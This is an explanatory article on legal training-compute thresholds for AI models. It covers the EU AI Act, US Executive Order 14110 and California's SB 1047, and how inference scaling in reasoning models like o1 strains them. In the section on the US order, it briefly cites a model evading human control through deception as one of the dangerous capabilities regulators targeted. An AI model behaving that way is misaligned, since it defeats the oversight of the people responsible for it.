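# Proposals to add inference and capability triggers to training-compute thresholds, 2024–2025

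## How a training-compute threshold works in law

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set by law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model has duties that other developers do not. Between 2023 and 2025, the European Union, the US government and the California legislature all used thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations to identify models that might cause large-scale harm. They assumed that more training computation produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model can do more damage.

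In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Developers train such models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the answers tend to improve with more computation per question. Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation spent on answering. Researchers and lawmakers have since discussed adding other triggers: the computation spent on answering, a wider count of training, scores on standard tests, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the size or reach of the company. How much any of these would add depends on what the original thresholds measured and what happened to a developer who crossed one.

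### What the thresholds count

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent. The American texts also count integer operations, which are the same steps on whole numbers. A threshold applies to the total number of operations over the whole of training, not to the speed of the chips, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

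A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. In pre-training, the first and usually by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour through methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, which doesn't change the parameters.

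For pre-training there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly another 4, which brings the total to six. Inference needs only the first step, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token. The estimate ignores some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number used.

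The example used from here on is a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training it takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold and about an eleventh of the American one. This would take nearly 48,000 chip-weeks on A100 chips at full speed, and real chips run well below full speed. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would bring the total above 10^25 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and this computation does not count toward the total, however many answers the model gives users.

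### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers, which it calls providers, apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to the first condition. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities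 once its cumulative training compute exceeds that figure. Capability has therefore been the legal criterion from the start, and training compute is rebuttable evidence of it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, Article 52(3) obliges it to reject them, and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on.

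Conversely, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII to the Act and reproduced by Holistic AI, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, capability benchmarks and evaluations, the number of registered end-users, and reach in the EU market. A model is presumed to have high market impact once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission could therefore designate the example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on its test results or its customers. A provider that disagrees may ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

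Recital 111 describes what counts toward the cumulative total. It is part of the preamble, which guides how the Act is read but creates no duties of its own. In the copy published by the compliance company Holistic AI, the total covers activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Synthetic data generation means running a model to write training material.) Counting these activities could put the example model over the threshold, which it would cross with a little over 10^24 FLOP more, or about 11% of its pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, according to Heim and Koessler, which would leave the model below the threshold. The largest case they know of, apart from one small robotics model, took about 14%, which would put the model over.

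Under Recital 111, the threshold should also change with technology and be supplemented by benchmarks and indicators of model capability. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The legislators had thus already planned for a capability trigger alongside the compute threshold.

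None of this was binding yet when o1 appeared. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, but Article 51 did not apply until 2 August 2025.

### The American reporting line

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these models mostly by what they can do. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful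 cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

A company cannot know before training whether its model will fit that description. Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the order therefore required reports for any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them covers many developers, and there is little evidence that the tools' abilities grow with compute.

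A company above either threshold had to tell the government about its training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how those weights were protected. It also had to report the results of any red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous behaviour, and any safety measures it had taken. The order did not require a company to run the tests or to hold back a model that did badly. Heim and Koessler observe that the reporting duty still encouraged companies to test, since an empty report would look irresponsible.

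Another reporting duty applied to any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds made a large practical difference. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in Europe that an official report put above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Estimates put several others above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4. No official report put any model above the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The US order covered only future models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

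### California's safety duties

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, had passed both chambers of the legislature by 29 August 2024 and reached the governor on 9 September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan. He had not yet acted on it when o1 came out, and he vetoed it later that month.

The bill defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Heim and Koessler estimate the compute cost of a 10^26-operation training run at $70 million, using a rental price that they call rather optimistic. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years for machine-learning chips. If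 that continued, the cost condition alone would have raised the effective compute threshold over time, even though the bill adjusted the dollar figure for inflation.

Under a separate test for fine-tuning, a developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties for it. The test applied only where the starting model was covered, so someone who fine-tuned the example model at the same expense would not have met it.

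The duties went beyond reporting. Before training began, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, make sure it could carry out a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol that included a procedure for testing the model. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An independent auditor was to check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any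 model that met the main cost test, those maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million.

### What a wrong classification costs

Any compute threshold will misclassify some models, and the consequences depend on the legal instrument. Suppose a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless. Under the executive order, its developer would have filed reports for little benefit. Under the AI Act, the developer has to notify the Commission and then either carry out the evaluations and other obligations or prove that the model should be exempt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to build the ability to shut the model down, publish a redacted safety protocol and pay an auditor. The bill's definition of a covered model had no exemption for developers who could show that their model was safe.

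A threshold can also miss a dangerous model that falls below it, and o1 made this problem more pressing. The AI Act had the best remedy on paper, because the Commission can designate a single model without changing the threshold, provided it learns enough about the model to do so. The Secretary of Commerce could have rewritten the technical conditions, but only for all developers at once. California's bill would have required a state agency to revise the compute figures by January 2027 and every year after that. Until the first revision, the bill would not have covered a model below 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities, and the $100 million condition would have remained after the revision.

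### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as a way to select models that deserve regulators' attention and careful study by their developers. Evaluations of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. Because training compute is a crude measure, they argue, it should trigger only light, provisional duties, and burdensome or final duties should wait for a better measure. Some precautions can follow directly from the compute figure, but developers should be free to drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other fields of law already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

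They argue that compute suits this purpose largely because developers can calculate it early and outsiders can check it. A developer can work out the figure from the planned architecture and data before training starts, early enough to secure the model against theft during training, but can test a model only once it exists. Outsiders can check the figure because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or design. Training cost also rises with compute. At their prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million and one of 10^26 costs $70 million, excluding staff and any computing outside the final pre-training run, so a high enough threshold spares universities and small firms. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because cutting it makes the model worse for a given architecture and algorithm, whereas a developer could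 hold down a benchmark score while keeping the model's abilities.

The claim about measurement is weaker for models near the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of counting compute exists, but reply that the details hardly matter while the compute of large training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is a fair answer for a regulator watching the frontier, but it helps less with the example model, whose status depends on an 11% difference and on whether fine-tuning counts. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the total, contrary to Recital 111. Their reasons are that the known scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, concern pre-training, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that downstream developers fine-tune so often that measuring it each time would be impractical.

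The executive order fit their principle well because it mainly required information. They find the AI Act mostly consistent with it, provided that the codes of practice detailing the Act's duties base the required safeguards on evaluation results. SB 1047 fits less well because, although its ban on release depended on a risk assessment, its shutdown and audit duties depended only on computation and cost.

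They concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" because it correlates only loosely with prediction error, as does prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. It is also unclear whether to lower a threshold because better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, or raise it because cheaper chips bring smaller firms over a fixed line.

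Post-training is a harder problem because it can add a lot of capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the example model, that would be equivalent to training with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but the training-compute figure used in the law would not change. They argue that regulators should set the threshold by looking at finished systems, including post-training, and perhaps leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future techniques. They think it unlikely that enhancements would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

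They also recognized that pre-training might become less important to a model's final capabilities, which would make compute a poorer guide to risk or no guide at all. Using figures from July 2024, two months before o1 was released, they expected any such change to be gradual.

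## How far inference compute can replace training compute

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, charts the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for the best American high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the trained model uses to reason before answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the compute by the same factor. Training thresholds can count the first kind of compute but leave out the second. How much this omission matters depends on how far developers can substitute one for the other.

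### What the o1 charts show

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its charts. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads each axis as covering a factor of 100, and a later version of the charts with relative units confirms this. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%.

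The research organisation Epoch AI doubts that the charts support such a precise reading. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the slopes come from a handful of points and that better training algorithms can change them a lot. But it agrees that, for tasks a model can solve with more inference, spending on inference often seems more efficient than spending on more reinforcement learning.

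Reinforcement learning counts as training because it changes the model's parameters, which inference does not. The developer pays for it once, and every later user gets the improved model. A long answer leaves the model unchanged, so the user has to pay for the extra reasoning again on the next question. When training ends, nobody can know how much compute will go to inference in total, since much of it depends on how customers choose to use the model.

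Reinforcement learning also used little compute in the first reasoning models, something like 1% on top of pre-training by Ord's estimate. This would bring the example model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 9.09 × 10^24. Even an extra 10%, his illustration for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, would bring it only to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. He argues that this additional training mostly gave the models the ability to use longer answers. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. Sonnet 3.7 did somewhat better at equal answer length, but most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

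A model can spend inference compute on a longer chain of thought or on several separate attempts at the same problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. OpenAI reported results for both. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME exams, against 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. o1 reached 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

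### Exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, had tried to measure the exchange for Epoch more than a year before o1. They asked how much extra inference would make up for a given cut in training compute while performance stayed the same. Their general answer was one to two orders of magnitude of inference for about one order of training, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. They expected the terms to vary with the task:

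| Kind of task | Extra inference per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking of answers and many low-cost attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

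Villalobos and Atkinson based their estimates partly on the board game Hex, where a program can search through more or fewer possible moves before it plays. At low levels of play, a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search replaced one order of training. They also used results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for a coding problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, about 1.45 orders of extra sampling replaced one order of training, and more sampling could not replace any more training. The figures in the last row of the table are much less certain, because they extrapolate a curve over twice the range of the data. Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data on how chains of thought scale to fit a curve for them, so their numbers come from techniques other than the one that made o1 work.

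In February 2025 Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turned this work and an earlier study of board games into a rule of thumb:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

The underlying studies suggested a weight between 0.5 and 1, and 0.7 is near the middle of that range. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ten thousand is four orders of magnitude, so the effective total is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which he rounds to 10^27. The model would then perform like one trained with compute well above both the American and European thresholds, although its own training compute is below both.

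The example model's pre-training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24.95. Using 100 times as much inference compute adds 1.4 to the exponent, which gives 10^26.35, or about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. By the same rule, the model would need 16% more inference compute to match a model at the European threshold, and 31 times as much to match one at the American threshold. A hundredfold increase turns a 1,000-token answer into a 100,000-token answer, which takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or somewhat more because the simple estimate omits the extra computation that very long texts require. The model would have to write about 450 million such answers before its inference compute matched its pre-training compute.

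These results are sensitive to the weight. With a weight of 0.5, the example model with 100 times the inference comes out at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, still short of the American threshold, and with a weight of 1 it reaches 9 × 10^26. Ord's model with 10,000 times the inference could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. Ord dropped the formula in a revised version published that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). He wrote instead that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and that the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. He kept the example of the 10^24 model, though its four orders of magnitude of extra inference may well exceed the point where gains plateau.

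### Where the exchange stops working

Ord had raised the problem of plateaus in February too. Many techniques reach a level of performance that more inference will not improve, and getting past it takes substantial work by researchers and engineers. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. The rule is therefore a better guide to what a leading laboratory may achieve than to what a customer or a thief could do with the same model. Ord's counterexample was o3, which in a published test used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without hitting a plateau. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so some of the improvement must come from training.

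One cause of plateaus is the need to choose among attempts. If a system generates a thousand answers and an outside check reliably spots a correct one, more attempts keep raising the chance of success. If the system must pick a few answers itself, its mistakes eventually cancel the benefit of having more to pick from. OpenAI saw this difference when it entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with a version of o1 that had extra programming training. The model generated many programs per problem, submitted 50 and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal line, without any selection method. Few real tasks come with a free check that can be used without limit, but Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as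 one that might. Even with such a check, the returns can run out. In the mathematics data they looked at, accuracy levelled off even though one correct attempt was enough for a problem to count as solved.

How much training compute inference can replace also varies by subject. Ord expects inference to help most with work that people do slowly and methodically, and with answers that a program can check. The science scores in OpenAI's announcement fit this fairly well. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of expert-level questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. The two models differ in training as well as in answer length, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of inference. Still, a rule of thumb that fits mathematics could badly overstate how much extra inference helps with a task that depends on remembered facts.

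Models cannot do some tasks without more training, however much inference compute they use. Epoch AI cites many of the tasks that the testing organisation METR uses to measure how long a job an AI system can complete. More reinforcement learning enabled models to do such tasks, though largely by teaching them to make good use of long outputs. Training therefore affects both how well a model does with a short answer and how much inference compute it can use before its performance plateaus.

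### Evidence from public test runs

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) is the fullest attempt to test how far inference compute can replace training compute in reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A threshold that low would be especially vulnerable if inference could replace training without limit.

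He collected test runs published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, each with a score and the number of tokens the model produced, and matched them to Epoch's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute, and again for models released in different half-years.

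Scores flattened beyond some number of tokens in every release period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, as did newer models. On most of the tests, the budget at which scores peaked grew over time, but the slope of the improvement showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits how well a model can perform with more inference compute, and that thresholds therefore remain useful.

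The method gives stronger support for the comparison between large and small training runs than for the plateau. Each curve joins different models that used different numbers of tokens, so a flat stretch may mean that some models use more tokens without being better. Any curve also flattens near the top because a test score can't exceed 100%. The data leave out repeated sampling with answer checking, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the longest useful range. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this gap and adds that there are too few data to show whether the diminishing returns are easing for models with the same training compute.

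He estimates the exchange rate from the number of tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of training, or a weight of 0.71 in Ord's formula. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected weight is about 0.86, so inference is a better substitute than he reports. With that weight and 100 times the inference, the example model would perform like one trained with nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

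Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a bigger model does more arithmetic per token. If developers split a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between parameters and data, the bigger model has about three times as many parameters. A smaller model that uses 14 times as many tokens would then need only four or five times as much compute. This is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 14, but it isn't a better estimate, because real models don't follow that split closely.

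A cleaner comparison uses two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day. The larger used about nine times as much training compute, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23, and scored higher on every test at every token budget. Which model gained more from longer reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, which sets programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests an AI agent in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. Each model was tested at only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the comparison can't show whether the gains level off.

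Ruiloba Portilla infers that inference replaces training best on harder and longer tasks, but his data suggest that for a small model it works worst on those tasks. If the larger model gains more from each increase in tokens, giving both models more tokens widens the gap, and the small model is least able to catch up on the tests where it is furthest behind. This mildly favors a training threshold, though the evidence comes from one pair of models.

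Ord and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on the exchange rate, and even the corrected figure falls within Ord's initial range of 0.5 to 1, but they disagree about how far the rate holds. Ord's 10^24 model has to gain nearly three orders of magnitude in effective training compute. This is near the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson considered possible, since they thought a combination of techniques could save two or three orders at most, unless answers were easy to check. The example model, which gains 1.4 orders from 100 times the inference, stays well within that limit. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about models somewhat below a threshold than about models trained with a thousandth of the compute of those they are supposed to match.

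### Inference that goes into the next model

Besides inference after release, Ord describes a second route, in which the developer uses extra inference before release to produce training data. A reasoning model writes many proofs or computer programs, and the developer trains the next model on those that pass a checker. For work with no clear right answer, such as essays, the developer could run several rounds of editing and keep only the best results. In its simple form, this approach relieves a shortage of good training data and lets pre-training grow again.

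The more dramatic version repeats the cycle, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program started with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. DeepMind had it play 25,000 games against itself, calling the network thousands of times to search ahead before each move. The search made its play much stronger but used much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it could play better without searching, and started the next round from the improved network. Within three days AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

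A language model built this way would give good answers without long reasoning, because its parameters would already hold what an earlier model had needed long reasoning to find. Limits on inference after release would therefore do little to restrict it. Ord expects the inference used to build the model to count as training compute under the AI Act, although the Act requires oversight only once the model is on the EU market. He was unsure whether the cycle would work for language models, because it might level off quickly or need ever larger models. In his October 2025 version, he adds that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it, which should "give pause regarding its usefulness".

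Ruiloba Portilla takes this second route more seriously than the first, but his evidence for it is indirect. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes each token cheaper to produce. His median estimate is that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold, and Epoch AI puts the decline in the cost of a given capability at only 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper inference would make synthetic training data cheaper, but companies that serve millions of customers want cheaper inference anyway, so the trend is weak evidence that any of them has started the cycle.

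The evidence is firmer that post-training has changed how much training compute a leading model needs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, which had not happened before in the GPT series. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. Reasoning techniques then let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the test. The figure also includes the benefit of longer answers, so it can't be added to the gain from Ord's rule.

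OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. In Epoch's view, it lacked the time, data and compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. GPT-5 nonetheless outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, so ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. A tenfold reduction in training compute can also bring a model below a legal threshold. A developer might now need only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, to reach a level of performance that once took 5 × 10^25.

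Epoch AI expected this dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only while it made up a small share of that total. By July 2025, xAI was suggesting that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If the developer of the example model did the same, the model's training compute would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the European threshold as long as post-training counts.

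## How commentators judged the thresholds after o1

Commentators disagreed about how badly o1 had weakened training-compute thresholds, partly because they were arguing about different claims. One was that thresholds miss some dangerous models. Another was that training compute no longer shows which of two models is more capable. The most damaging was that training compute no longer works even as a first filter for selecting models to study more closely. A threshold can easily miss some dangerous models and still work as a first filter.

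### Hooker's objections, made before o1

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024, two months before o1. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) summarised her case as five objections and replied to each in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

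One objection to compute thresholds is that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, since small models often beat larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms will keep giving small models abilities that once took more compute. But they reply that the AI Act lets the Commission designate such models for their capabilities or impact, so the threshold can focus on the largest training runs. This answer works only for the European law, since the US order included no such power.

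Hooker also objected that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 FLOP has a clear scientific justification. In their reply, Erben and colleagues concede much of this. They think legislators probably chose 10^25 to catch the most advanced models of the time, and they see no clear answer to where the line should be. They argue that the regulator should work out how many models it can examine properly, perhaps the top 10 to 20, and set the threshold to catch about that many. This method bases the threshold on the regulator's capacity and doesn't consider how dangerous the excluded models are.

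On measurement, Hooker complained that the rules lack guidance on counting compute for newer architectures or low-precision arithmetic. Erben and colleagues propose that developers estimate total compute twice, once with the formula 6ND and once by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 in a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, so they recommend taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product). This is precise enough for a model far above the threshold, but not for the example model. If its hardware estimate were 1.4 times its 6ND estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the European threshold.

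Low-precision designs are a harder case. For BitNet, which stores each parameter in about one bit, the study suggests that the multiplier in the formula could fall from 6 to 0.16, which would reduce the example model's count to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues advise counting the operations a model actually performs, and they derive the 0.16 from a 38-fold saving in energy instead. Hooker's objection seems to stand for such models.

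Hooker's remaining objections were that training compute leaves out data quality and optimisation techniques, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. Erben and colleagues answer both by saying that regulators should keep adjusting the figure. This is in tension with their first reply, that the Commission did not need to lower the threshold to cover small, capable models, and they recommend raising it. The replies are consistent only if the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day. If it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, Hooker is right, because better data and algorithms will gradually make any constant figure too high.

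### Ball's forecast

Within about a week of o1's release, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* that thresholds based on training compute "are probably going to fail". He argued that most regulation of AI models assumed both that developers could make a model much more capable only by making it bigger and that training compute determined what it could do. He thought o1 had disproved the first assumption and complicated the second.

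Ball's best example was o1-mini, the smallest of the new models. It answered so quickly that he thought it was quite small, perhaps small enough to run on a home computer. Yet it beat GPT-4o and the largest version of Meta's Llama on the AIME mathematics exam. He concluded that a future model of this kind might have dangerous coding abilities and still fall below every proposed threshold.

Ball suspected that o1-mini and o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released at the same time, both fell below the European and American thresholds, but he had no figures for their training compute. He was probably right about the American threshold, but this proves little, because as of July no official report had put any model above it. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a better test. If reinforcement learning added only about 1% to training compute, as Ord estimated for the first reasoning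 models, each model was on the same side of that threshold as its base model, unless the base model was just below it.

Ball also reported that the new models did notably worse than GPT-4o on many standard prompts, so they were "more capable" only for some kinds of work. His expectations for the following months were more favorable to thresholds than his headline verdict. He expected language models to keep growing, governments to remain able to see the large training runs, and developers to then apply o1's method to the larger models. In that case, a threshold would still cover the leading companies' best models.

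Ball expected researchers around the world to learn to get new abilities out of existing models, and thought some of them would be invisible to the American government. He also expected a Chinese company to produce something similar to o1 within a few months. By February 2025, Ord was citing R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alongside o1. Ball didn't think regulators could fix the problem by watching inference, because that would mean monitoring everybody's use of language models and would push some users toward computing services beyond the state's reach. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI.

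### Heim and his co-authors

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds shortly before o1, and Heim kept the same basic position in later joint work. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, wrote their article in November 2024 and updated it after President Trump revoked the US order. They call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

Some commentators acknowledge that compute used outside training also affects risk, in two ways. More inference compute lets someone run more copies of a model or run it faster, which makes a cyberattack or disinformation campaign larger without improving the model, an effect that a training threshold could never have measured. Inference compute can also improve a model's answers, so a developer could get an equally capable system with less training compute.

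Pistillo and colleagues keep the filter partly because dangerous abilities may take developers by surprise. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If larger models can suddenly do things that smaller ones can't, it makes sense to examine the largest most closely, since there may not yet be a test for the new ability. Some researchers think such jumps are an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, as with a mathematical answer, which is either right or wrong.

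This is a good argument for watching the largest models, but o1 weakened the case for watching only those. If the extra training behind o1's jump on AIME used as little compute as Ord estimates, surprises can also come from models whose training compute has hardly changed.

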